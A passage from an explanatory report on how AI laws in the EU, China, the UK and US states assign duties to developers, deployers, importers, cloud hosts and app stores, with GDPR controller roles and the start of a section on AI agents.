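The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its use, so Lab A would have had no duties merely for supplying a general-purpose model. On 29 November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed to make this explicit. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the presidency's reasoning that general-purpose AI has no "intended purpose" of the kind on which the Act depended. A company that used such AI for a high-risk purpose would have had the duties instead.

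Lilian Edwards, a law professor, criticised this in an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute. According to Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022), she wrote that the text was "clearly aimed at catching the downstream adapter or deployer", which in the hiring case would have been Firm B.

The French presidency reversed the position on 13 May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes new articles that gave suppliers of general-purpose systems some of the high-risk duties if customers might use those systems for high-risk purposes. The stated aim, "a fair sharing of responsibilities", is the closest the EU record comes to a principle for allocating duties.

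OpenAI released ChatGPT more than six months later, on 30 November 2022. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. That popularity came too late to explain why general-purpose AI first entered the draft, but it probably helps to explain why the final Act has separate duties for models. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). The Parliament's version included specific duties for the developers of foundation models.

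In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models in the EU AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were young companies trying to compete with American developers. The provisional agreement of 9 December kept binding duties, but reserved the heavier ones for models with systemic risk. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes the result as a track parallel to the Act's original risk categories.

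### Inherited law

Lawmakers often start from statutes they already have. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe that the Commission adapted its conformity assessments from EU product safety law. That law puts the main duties on manufacturers, which helps explain why the EU chose Firm B. China's Interim Measures make a chatbot's provider responsible as a producer of online content, a role that already existed in Chinese internet law. Colorado enforces its AI Acts through consumer protection law, and the UK mostly left its sector laws as they were.

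This explanation does not fit the EU's rules for general-purpose models well. A product safety regulator checks whether a product is safe for its purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The Slovenian presidency therefore left Lab A out when it followed the inherited approach. Legislators had to depart from that approach to include it.

A broader version of this explanation is based on political values. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's description of the US as market-driven, the EU as rights-oriented and China as state-led. It also cites Wenlong Li's objection that these labels miss the conflicts within each jurisdiction. The labels are too broad to predict who holds the duties, since even within the US, California's frontier law binds developers and Illinois's hiring law binds employers.

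### The agency that wrote the rule

China is the clearest example of the drafting agency influencing who bears the duties. The Cyberspace Administration of China supervises online content, and it wrote rules for companies that provide AI content to the public. Ten departments jointly issued the later ethics review measures, which also cover research and development.

Negotiators' expertise does not explain the EU's choice well. According to a 2022 progress report from the Council of the EU, governments negotiated the AI Act in the Council's telecoms working party, yet the Act does not resemble telecoms law. The Commission had already based its draft on product safety, so the working party's expertise may have come too late to change the structure.

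The draft from China's internet regulator was broader than the final Interim Measures. Seven departments issued the final text, including the National Development and Reform Commission, whose job is to promote economic growth. Their involvement may have narrowed the rules, but it isn't clear from the two texts who asked for the change.

### Where the developers are

Hacker and colleagues divide countries into a few "developer states", mainly the US and China, and many "deployer states" that use models from abroad. A small deployer state can pass a law that binds a foreign developer, but it may be unable to seize the developer's assets or question its staff. It can enforce duties much more easily against local companies that use AI.

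The UK fits this explanation quite well. It leaves most duties with users, and its business secretary argues that a national AI law could cost Britain access to the newest models. However, he made that argument more than three years after the government chose its approach, and the 2023 White Paper relied mainly on regulators' expertise and flexibility.

The EU depends on foreign models too, but it made their developers duty-holders. In *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, Ruschemeier and Bareis see the AI Act as a reaction to the growing power of non-European platforms. A lack of local developers may therefore lead lawmakers to avoid duties they can't enforce, or it may make them readier to impose duties because the cost falls on foreign companies. The EU can impose such duties more easily than a small country can, because few large developers would want to give up its market.

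California can easily reach the many AI developers based there, but it also has more to lose if they leave. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he noted in his message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### The harm that lawmakers feared

California's laws support this explanation most clearly. Its frontier law, which covers catastrophic risk, binds developers. Its rules on automated decisions bind the business that uses the tool, and its companion chatbot law binds the operator. The same state chose a different duty-holder for each harm, and each choice is close to what Calabresi's test would suggest.

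The UK is an exception, because its ministers have voiced similar fears about the most capable models but developers there have no matching duties. Fear of a harm seems to influence whom a law binds, but it doesn't seem to be enough to make lawmakers pass one.

The choice of duty-holder may also influence which risks a bill covers. A sponsor who knows that a bill covering thousands of businesses would fail might limit it to catastrophic risk, because only a handful of companies train models large enough to pose that risk.

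### Lobbying and competition

SB 1047 was considerably stricter than the law that replaced it. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, be able to shut their models down completely, and hire outside auditors. A company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would also have counted as a developer. Hacker and colleagues find this threshold clear but say it can fail to track risk, since a cheap change can also make a model more dangerous.

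OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by size, measured by the computing power used to train them, so his stated objection doesn't explain the difference between the two very well. SB 53 replaced most of the safety duties with disclosure requirements and bound fewer kinds of company, which suited the industry better.

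New York followed a similar course. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write that the state's first text differed markedly from California's in definitions, obligations and penalties, until an amendment introduced in January 2026 aligned the two. They call this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. Illinois fits the pattern less well, because it copied most of the same law a few months later but included the outside audits that New York had dropped under industry pressure.

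Colorado also scaled back its requirements after pressure from business and the xAI lawsuit. The 2026 Act requires much less of developers and deployers, but it still binds both and adds companies that only sell a covered tool. Lobbying seems to have affected the duties themselves more than the choice of duty-holders.

Competition with other countries is the main public argument for relieving developers of obligations. The University of Turku analysis describes a White House framework of March 2026 whose declared goal was American dominance in AI. The framework asked Congress to stop states from regulating model development or holding developers liable for other people's misuse. States could still protect consumers, so more of the remaining duties would probably fall on deployers. The analysis describes the framework as closely aligned with what the major AI companies wanted.

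China may have narrowed its 2023 draft for a similar reason, since the change eased the burden on developers. The final Measures encourage innovation as well as imposing controls, but that doesn't prove that competition with the US caused the change.

### How far the cases can separate the explanations

| Explanation | What documents show | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited law | Which older laws the drafters borrowed from | That they would otherwise have chosen another duty-holder |
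| Drafting agency | Who wrote and issued each text | That another agency would have written it differently |
| Location of developers | Politicians' remarks about local companies and access to models | That these concerns decided the outcome |
| Feared harm | The harms that each law defines | Whether the fear came first, or the choice of companies to regulate |
| Lobbying and competition | Companies' positions, lawsuits and changes between drafts | That pressure caused a particular change |

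About ten jurisdictions are too few to test five explanations that often overlap. In China, inherited law, the drafting agency and the feared harm could each explain the choice of the service provider, so the final rules can't show which mattered most. The cases aren't independent either. New York and Illinois borrowed from California, and Park argues that South Korea modelled its Act on the EU's.

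Changes within one jurisdiction are more informative than differences between jurisdictions, because much else stays the same. Between November 2021 and December 2023, the EU went from excluding general-purpose AI to regulating its developers. Product safety law, the institutions involved and the location of the leading developers hardly changed over that period, so none of them can explain the reversal alone. New technology, new fears and political bargaining are likelier causes, though the French text shows that the change began before ChatGPT was released. California's separate laws also allow a comparison within one state, between laws that address different harms.

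On this evidence, the harm lawmakers feared probably best explains who has a duty, while lobbying best explains how demanding that duty is. Earlier law explains much of the form the duties take, such as the EU's conformity assessments and China's content controls. Interviews with drafters or records of private negotiations could change this assessment, especially for China, where the public record contains the least about how officials reached their decisions.

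## What must importers, distributors, cloud hosts, model hubs and app stores do?

Employer E might not have the CV tool without Reseller D and Cloud C, though neither company builds it or uses it to choose staff. The EU requires companies like D to make certain checks before they sell a high-risk system, and asks much less of hosts like C. China also requires app stores and content platforms to make checks. In the US, two proposals would have required cloud companies to check their customers, but neither has become law.

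### Importers, distributors and representatives in the EU

Suppose Firm B is American and Reseller D is German. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, D is an importer if it places a system bearing the name of a non-EU company on the EU market. If Firm B were French, D would be a distributor, meaning anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available in the EU. A non-EU provider of a high-risk system must appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that deals with regulators on its behalf.

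| | Importer | Distributor | Authorised representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | The provider has done the conformity assessment, written the technical documentation and appointed a representative; the CE mark, declaration and instructions are there | The CE mark, declaration and instructions are there; the provider and importer have given their contact details; the provider has a quality management system | The provider has done the conformity assessment and written the declaration and technical documentation |
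| If something is wrong | Do not place the system on the market; if it presents a risk, tell the provider, the representative and the authorities | Do not sell it; correct, withdraw or recall copies already sold, or ensure that someone else does; report risks | End the contract with the provider and tell the authority why |
| Records | Keep the declaration, instructions and any certificate for 10 years | Show the authority, on request, what checks it made | Keep the declaration, technical documentation and any certificate for 10 years |

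D mostly checks paperwork. Firm B assesses its own hiring tool, so D only confirms that Firm B has done so. If the documents are complete but Firm B never compared the pass rates of older and younger applicants, D can still lawfully import the tool. But if D has good reason to think that the tool breaks the Act, for instance because a customer complains that it rejects nearly everyone over 50, D must stop placing it on the market until Firm B has fixed it. Only the distributor's article expressly requires action on copies already sold. An importer must cooperate with the authorities, but Article 23 doesn't require it to start a recall itself.

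The rules come from product law, and some of them don't suit software. Importers and distributors must ensure that storage and transport don't affect a system's compliance, which makes sense for a medical scanner but makes little sense for downloaded software. The representative's role suits software better, because it gives regulators someone in their jurisdiction to question when the provider is abroad.

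The importer's duties start on the same postponed dates as the provider's, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 23*. The Act defines importers and distributors only for AI systems, so Lab A's model on its own has no importer.

### What Cloud C owes as a supplier

Cloud C is neither an importer nor a distributor if it only rents servers to Firm B. It may still need a written agreement with Firm B, because Article 25(4) covers anyone who supplies services or components for a high-risk system. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 88 Written agreement on the provision of information*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions suppliers that help with training, testing or integrating a model. Renting out servers is less directly connected to the AI than that work, but the term "services" is broad enough to include it. The agreement might cover security, access to logs and notice of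 outages.

C's role is larger if it also sells access to Lab A's model. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives Microsoft and Amazon as examples of cloud companies that host other developers' models in this way. Firm B might then have a contract with C but not with Lab A. Article 53 would still require Lab A to give Firm B general information about the model's capabilities and limits. But if Firm B wanted to know whether Lab A had tested the model on older people's CVs, C might not know, and Lab A might have no contractual reason to answer.

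Schnurr worries that suppliers who find the duty unclear or excessive will refuse to sell to customers that build high-risk systems, which would be especially harmful in fields such as medicine. Nobody can test this prediction yet, because the duty doesn't apply until the high-risk rules do. The AI Office could reduce the uncertainty by publishing voluntary model contract terms, as the Act allows.

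Suppliers of open-source tools and components don't need a written agreement. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages them to publish model cards and similar documents instead. This exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that developers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to give documentation to firms that build on their models, unless the model has systemic risk. Yet if Firm B downloads such a model for its CV tool, Article 25(4) requires Firm B and the developer to agree in writing on what information Firm B needs, even though the developer may not know that Firm B exists.

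### When a host becomes a distributor or provider

The AI Act has no category for cloud hosts or model hubs. It leaves in place the liability rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Under those rules, a host isn't liable for illegal material that a customer stores unless the host knows about it and fails to act quickly. This protection probably doesn't excuse a host from its own duties, for example as a distributor.

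Under the Commission's guidelines, a lab that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The other answers below are interpretations of the Act's definitions.

| What the company does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Rents servers to Firm B | Host, and perhaps a supplier under Article 25(4) |
| Stores a model that Lab A has uploaded | Host |
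| Sells access to Lab A's model under Lab A's name | Supplier under Article 25(4) if the customer builds a high-risk system |
| Sells licences for Firm B's CV tool in its own online shop | Distributor, or importer if it is in the EU and first places a non-EU firm's tool on the market |
| Sells the CV tool under its own name | Provider |

Intermediaries are hardest to classify when their role falls between storing a system and selling it. A distributor "makes available" a system, meaning it supplies the system in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A hub that stores a free CV tool among thousands of other files can argue that the uploader is the supplier. That argument is much weaker for a shop that advertises the tool, signs up the customer and takes the payment.

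*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) criticises the Act for barely considering these platforms, though they could be pivotal in spotting risks and passing on information. The paper calls for every company in the supply chain to share what others need to deal with incidents once a product is on the market. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud businesses, supported the project. Their support makes the call for wider information-sharing duties, which would cover both companies, more credible, but the paper's preference for flexible principles over fixed roles would also suit them.

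The EU's labelling duties also don't apply to hosts, which the Commission only encourages to preserve marks and labels. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) reports that the July 2026 guidelines also encourage hosts to help people detect AI-generated content. Suppose Employer E posts its recruitment video with the synthetic celebrity on a small video site, which compresses the file and destroys the hidden mark. The site has not broken the AI Act, even though downloaded copies no longer carry the mark. The largest platforms may have to label deepfakes as part of their separate duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks.

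### Whom an injured person can sue

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to show that anyone was careless.

Suppose Firm B, still American, sells a diagnostic tool built on Lab A's model, and a defect in the tool injures a patient in Germany. The patient can turn to these companies:

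1. Firm B, as the manufacturer, and Lab A too if its model was the defective component.
2. The importer and Firm B's authorised representative, because Firm B is outside the EU. The patient doesn't have to sue Firm B first.
3. A fulfilment service, which stores, packs or dispatches goods for other companies, if there is no importer or representative in the EU.
4. A distributor, if the patient can't identify any of these companies in the EU and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request.
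5. An online marketplace, on the same condition, if it presents the product so that an average consumer would think the marketplace or a trader under its control was supplying it.

The Directive gives Reseller D a stronger reason to be careful than the AI Act does. As the importer of the diagnostic tool, D could make every check in Article 23 and still have to compensate the patient, then try to recover the money from Firm B. D would therefore be sensible to ask for test results and proof of insurance before signing a contract. A representative has similar reasons to be careful about whom it represents.

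Fulfilment services matter less for AI that customers download, since nobody has to store or pack it. Hosting alone doesn't put Cloud C on the list, though a patient might argue that its service was a component if the tool couldn't work without it. The Directive doesn't help the rejected applicant, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or lost pay alone.

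### China's duties for app stores and platforms

China makes app stores partly responsible for the AI companion services described earlier. According to Latham & Watkins, a store must verify an app's safety assessment and filing status before listing it, and keep supervising it afterwards. If the store finds a violation, it must act, for example by refusing to list the app, issuing a warning, suspending the service or removing the app. If Firm B turned its careers chatbot into a companion for lonely jobseekers, it would need the safety assessment both to satisfy the regulator and to be listed in the store.

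The Labelling Measures, in force since September 2025, apply to a much wider range of AI products. When an app store reviews a new app, it must ask whether the app generates content with AI and, if so, check the developer's labelling materials. Platforms where people post content must look for the hidden mark in each file's metadata (the information stored with the file) and add a visible notice.

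| What the platform finds | What its notice must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden mark showing that AI made the content | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden mark, but the user declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other signs of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

The platform must also record its own name or code in the metadata, so that investigators can trace where the content has been. If a Chinese video site found the hidden mark or other signs of AI in Employer E's recruitment video, it would have to label the video even if Employer E had not declared it. The three kinds of notice let a platform show that it is unsure, but a person whose genuine video is labelled "suspected" may still lose viewers' trust.

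### What became of the US proposals

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It was based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers, and President Biden's AI order of October 2023 extended the idea to AI training. The rule would have required cloud companies to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

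Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The 2021 order remained in force, so the department kept a legal basis for the identity checks. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have issued a final rule.

California's SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers as well. It would have applied to computing clusters with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of capacity, it takes about 29 days.

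Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- identify the customer and ask about its business purpose
- assess whether it intended to train such a model
- keep records for the attorney general
- be able to shut down the customer's training and any models it was running there

These duties disappeared with the governor's veto.

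### Whether these companies make good checkpoints

Cloud companies seem best suited to checking very large training runs. Few have enough chips for one, and a run that occupies a whole cluster for weeks is easy to see from the customer's bill. If Lab A rented Cloud C's machines to train its newer model, C could identify Lab A, report the run and switch it off without understanding the model. However, customer checks miss developers such as Google that train models in their own data centres. A foreign developer could also avoid these checks by renting from a cloud company outside the US.

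C is much less able to check the CV tool. It can see that Firm B's software is running, but it cannot see that the scores disadvantage older applicants unless it reads confidential data it has no reason to open. Even then, it would need to know something about the vacancies to judge whether the scores were fair.

Large model hubs would struggle to review every model they host. Spending one hour on each of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues counted on Hugging Face would take 1,000 people about a year. A hub can more realistically require a model card with each upload and respond to warnings about particular models. Removing a dangerous model would stop new downloads from that hub but wouldn't affect copies that people already have.

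App stores can block a product before most phone users see it, but they have a reason to block too much. A Chinese store that lists an unassessed companion app may face regulatory action, while one that rejects a lawful careers chatbot loses only a little commission. A right of appeal would help Firm B, but a decision might come too late for a small company that depends on the launch.

Open-source developers could bear much of the burden of stricter checks. A volunteer who publishes a free tool for reading scanned CVs can't answer questions from every company that builds it into a hiring product. The EU exempts the volunteer from making written agreements with those companies. But if the law made hubs responsible for every upload, the hubs would probably ask the volunteer for much the same information, and some volunteers would stop publishing.

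## How well do data protection's controller and processor roles fit AI?

Cloud C has clearer duties under data protection law than under the EU AI Act because it stores the applicants' CVs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers nearly everything an organisation does with information about identifiable people, from collecting it to deleting it. Its two main roles, controller and processor, depend on who makes decisions about the data rather than who built or sold the product.

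### Who decides and who follows instructions

Under Article 4, a controller determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, alone or with others. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Employer E collects CVs to fill its vacancies, so it is a controller. If Firm B runs the CV tool for Employer E on Cloud C's servers, B and C are normally processors.

The controller has most of the duties. It needs a legal ground for using the data, must tell people what it does with them, and must be able to prove that it complies. Article 28 requires a contract that binds the processor to:

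- act only on the controller's documented instructions
- keep the data secure and confidential
- get the controller's authorisation before bringing in another processor
- help the controller assess risks and answer people's requests
- delete or return the data at the end
- allow audits

A processor that starts to decide the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing. Two companies that decide them together are joint controllers. Article 26 of the GDPR requires them to agree which of them will meet each obligation, but a person whose data they process can still exercise GDPR rights against either one.

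A 2018 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice shows how little the labels "controller" and "processor" matter. A German education company, Wirtschaftsakademie, had a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. The company never saw the personal data, but the court held it jointly responsible with Facebook because the company had enabled Facebook to collect the data by opening the page and could choose which groups of people the statistics covered. The court added that joint responsibility need not be equal.

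A year later the court ruled on Fashion ID, an online clothes shop with a Facebook "Like" button on its site. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if the visitors never clicked it and had no Facebook account. The court held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. So a company's role can change from one operation to the next. Both cases arose under the GDPR's predecessor, which defined a controller in much the same way.

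### From training to reuse

The UK kept the GDPR's roles after leaving the EU. In August 2024 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applied them to several AI supply chains. The table adapts the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* to the hiring case, assuming Firm B sends each CV to Lab A's model through a programming interface.

| | Lab A | Firm B | Employer E |
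|---|---|---|---|
| Training the general-purpose model on web data | Controller | No role | No role |
| Fine-tuning the tool on Employer E's past applications | Processor or joint controller, if it does the fine-tuning | Processor or joint controller | Controller |
| Scoring new applicants | Processor or joint controller | Processor or joint controller | Controller |
| Reusing applicants' CVs to improve a product | Controller, for its own model | Controller, for its own tool | Controller, but only for handing over the CVs |

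Lab A is the controller for the original training because it chooses the data. The roles are less certain if it pays another company to collect web pages. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has published draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that call for a case-by-case analysis of each company's role. A contractor that copies only the sites on Lab A's list is probably a processor, while one that designs its own dataset and sells it to several labs is probably a controller.

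The scoring stage is more contentious. Contracts often describe the customer as the controller and its AI suppliers as processors. The ICO thinks this is often wrong for "closed" models, which customers can use but not inspect or fundamentally change. Lab A chooses the training data, design and safeguards before Employer E uploads any CVs, and these largely determine how the model will treat them. The ICO therefore considers joint control more likely.

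Developers disagreed. They accepted that they were controllers for training, but said they had too little influence over their customers' purposes to be controllers afterwards. The ICO maintained its position in *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, published that December after 16 responses.

The ICO's argument is strongest where Lab A runs the model itself and can update it at any time. The argument is weaker if it relies only on Lab A's earlier design choices, since a spreadsheet company also decides how its software works and nobody regards it as a joint controller of its customers' payroll data. The ICO accepts that a developer that has only supplied a product may have no role in the processing. It is also doubtful whether Lab A shares Employer E's purpose of filling vacancies, and a court might not follow the ICO here.

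The roles are easier to assign when a developer reuses data. If Firm B keeps the CVs to retrain its tool, it is a controller because it is pursuing its own purpose. The ICO rejected some respondents' argument that a developer could remain a processor because its customers also benefit from a better product. Firm B would need Employer E's agreement and its own legal ground, and would generally have to inform the applicants. Employer E would have to justify handing over the CVs but, by the reasoning in Fashion ID, would probably not be responsible for the retraining.

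Firm B is the provider of the CV tool under the AI Act in all these situations. Under the GDPR it is a controller when it reuses the CVs and usually a processor when it hosts the tool. It is neither if Employer E installs the tool on its own servers and Firm B never receives any applicant's data.

Employer E's role as controller matters to the rejected applicant because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the employer relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a German agency's credit score was an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. Employer E is therefore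 unlikely to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter merely sign off the tool's rejections. Article 22 already applies, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet.

### Models that retain personal data

Lab A's responsibility for personal data may continue after training if the model has memorised some of that data. A model contains weights rather than a list of names and addresses, but researchers have extracted personal data from some models. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish regulator, set a test for when a model is anonymous. For every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

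Lab A has to support any claim of anonymity with evidence, such as records of how it filtered the training data and tests of whether known attacks work. A regulator may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only Lab A's staff can use. If Lab A can't show that its measures worked, the regulator may conclude that it has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Suppose Lab A had no legal ground for using some of its training data. The consequences depend on what the model retains and who uses it:

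- **Lab A runs a model that retains personal data.** The original breach may make this later use unlawful too, depending on the circumstances.
- **Another controller runs a copy that retains personal data.** That company must have made an appropriate assessment of whether Lab A developed the model lawfully.
- **The model is anonymous.** Lab A's breach doesn't affect the model's later use. The GDPR still covers the CVs that people put into it.

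If Employer E runs its own copy of the model, it is the other controller in the second case. It should consider where the training data came from, including any data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke the law. The EDPB expects a more detailed check when the use poses greater risks to the people whose data trained the model. This is a fairly modest demand. Employer E can search for public decisions against Lab A but can't inspect billions of web pages, and Lab A may not tell it which ones the model learned from.

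Employer E can't rely entirely on Firm B's paperwork either. The AI Act's declaration of conformity includes a statement that a high-risk system complies with EU data protection law. Regulators may consider the statement, but the EDPB does not treat it as conclusive.

Customers also have a commercial reason to check. A regulator can fine Lab A, order it to delete the unlawful data or, if milder measures aren't enough, order it to erase the whole model. Erasing the model would stop Firm B's tool from working if the tool calls it through an interface.

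Training AI on personal data may soon become easier to justify legally. On 21 October 2026 EU governments agreed to support looser rules for it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. This is their negotiating position on a wider reform of data law, and they still need the European Parliament's agreement. Under looser rules Lab A would be less likely to have trained its model unlawfully, but it would still be the controller.

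### Two laws for the same tool

Complying with the AI Act doesn't excuse a company from complying with the GDPR, or vice versa. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the AI Act as product safety regulation and the GDPR as a law that directly protects fundamental rights, and finds some tension between them. For example, Employer E will have to keep the CV tool's logs for at least six months, while the GDPR requires it to keep no more personal data than it needs. Teichmann thinks companies can reconcile these duties, because a legal duty to keep logs is a ground for processing the data, and Employer E can replace applicants' names with codes. But he wants AI and data protection regulators to coordinate their guidance on this, and warns that they could otherwise make inconsistent demands about the same system.

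The European Commission and the EDPB have promised joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. In March 2026 an EU official said that the guidelines would not wait for the amendments to the two laws (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, later suggested that the final version could arrive by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission and the EDPB do not appear to have released even a draft.

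### The same roles in China

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has close equivalents to the EU's controller and processor, but their names are confusing. The "personal information processor" decides the purpose and method of processing, like an EU controller. The "entrusted party" handles data for it under an agreement, like an EU processor, and may not go beyond the agreed purpose. Companies that decide the purpose and method together are jointly and severally liable if they cause harm.

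Employer E therefore has duties in China even though the generative AI rules don't bind it. Before it uses the CV tool for automated decisions, it must assess the effects on applicants and keep a record. If a decision seriously affects an applicant, they can ask for an explanation and refuse the decision if it was made by automated means alone.

Under the generative AI rules, Firm B would have a personal information processor's duties for its careers chatbot, and no one would first have to work out how much Lab A decides. This approach is quicker to apply and easier to enforce than the EU's test, but it may leave Lab A with too little responsibility.

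### What AI lawmakers could borrow

Firms cannot easily avoid a test of real control through contract wording. If Firm B calls itself a processor in its terms but trains its next product on the CVs, a regulator can ignore the label. The test can also cover new kinds of intermediary without an amendment, whereas the AI Act has no category for cloud hosts or model hubs.

Data protection law has also given regulators a way to deal with developers directly. The UK has no AI statute for developers. But on 8 October 2026 its Information Commission, the ICO's successor, announced data protection commitments from the largest model providers and set out what it expects of them, according to Jameson's *Mind the gap*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the big technology companies for the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026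 describes recent talks with several of them about AI agents and related model training.

The GDPR also makes it easier for an injured person to collect compensation than Colorado's division of fault does. Suppose an applicant loses €5,000 through identity theft because Firm B stored CVs insecurely and Employer E kept them for years longer than it needed to. The applicant can claim the full €5,000 from either company, which can recover the other's share. A processor such as Firm B is liable only if it broke its own duties or went outside the controller's lawful instructions.

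Mandatory contracts also seem useful, particularly because they require the processor to help the controller assess risks. The AI Act's rule on written agreements between providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers serves a similar purpose.

### Where the roles fit badly

The GDPR assumes that the processor follows the controller's instructions, but a small employer doesn't really instruct a large AI company. It accepts standard terms, picks a few settings and may learn by email that the supplier has changed the model. Under the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on the two roles, weak bargaining power does not excuse agreeing to unlawful terms, so in theory Employer E should find another supplier, though that is little help if every supplier offers a similar contract.

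Making the supplier a joint controller better reflects its power, but it may not correct the imbalance. One trade body told the ICO that the dominant company could use the joint arrangement to push its duties onto the other company. The ICO replied that contracts don't override the facts. A regulator would still have to investigate those facts, and few regulators will do that for one employer's hiring tool.

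A larger gap concerns companies that make a product but never handle its users' data. If Employer E runs the CV tool on its own servers, Firm B has no GDPR duties for the scoring, even if Firm B's design causes the bias. The GDPR's preamble only encourages software makers to build products that let customers comply. The AI Act puts most of its duties on companies like Firm B. The Act will also require Employer E to use Firm B's instructions in its GDPR impact assessment, which helps connect the two laws.

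The GDPR does not apply where there are no personal data, but an AI system that controls a chemical plant could cause a fatal accident using only temperature and pressure readings. Lawmakers could extend the roles to such systems by asking who decides the purposes and means of using the AI, but they would lose the clear starting point that personal data provide. A plant operator, a software vendor and a model developer each decide something about how the system works.

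The controller and processor roles fit AI worst when the risk comes from a model's dangerous abilities. Suppose Lab A trains a model lawfully and removes every trace of personal data, but the model can still help someone make a biological weapon. Lab A has complied with data protection law, and because the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself. If a customer then uses the model to design the weapon, the customer decides the purpose. So even if the controller test did not require personal data, it would point mainly to the customer, although Lab A is the company that could have tested for the ability before release.

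## Who is the provider and who is the deployer of an AI agent or a system built from many parts?

The CV tool has a fixed purpose, which Firm B chose when it built the tool. An AI agent works out how to reach a goal that a person gives it, and it may do things that no company in the supply chain planned. That makes the roles of provider and deployer harder to apply, because a company's duties depend on what a system is for and who decided that.

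### What separates an agent from other AI

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features of an agent. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, uses outside software such as email or a web browser, takes steps without asking for approval each time, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results.

A typical agent combines a general-purpose model, tools that connect the model to other systems, and a framework. The framework is the software that passes the goal to the model and carries out the steps the model chooses. When these parts come from several companies, the result is a compound system. One of the parts may itself be an agent.

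*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. A manager who tells an agent to "deal with my inbox" sets the goal and leaves the method to the agent. The company that built the agent can't list everything the agent will do, and the customer can often add tools and standing instructions without writing any code.

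An agent's surroundings can also matter as much as its design. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an agent that ran a vending machine using Anthropic's model Claude. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish, which tests at Anthropic's offices would not have predicted.

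### An office agent that screens applicants

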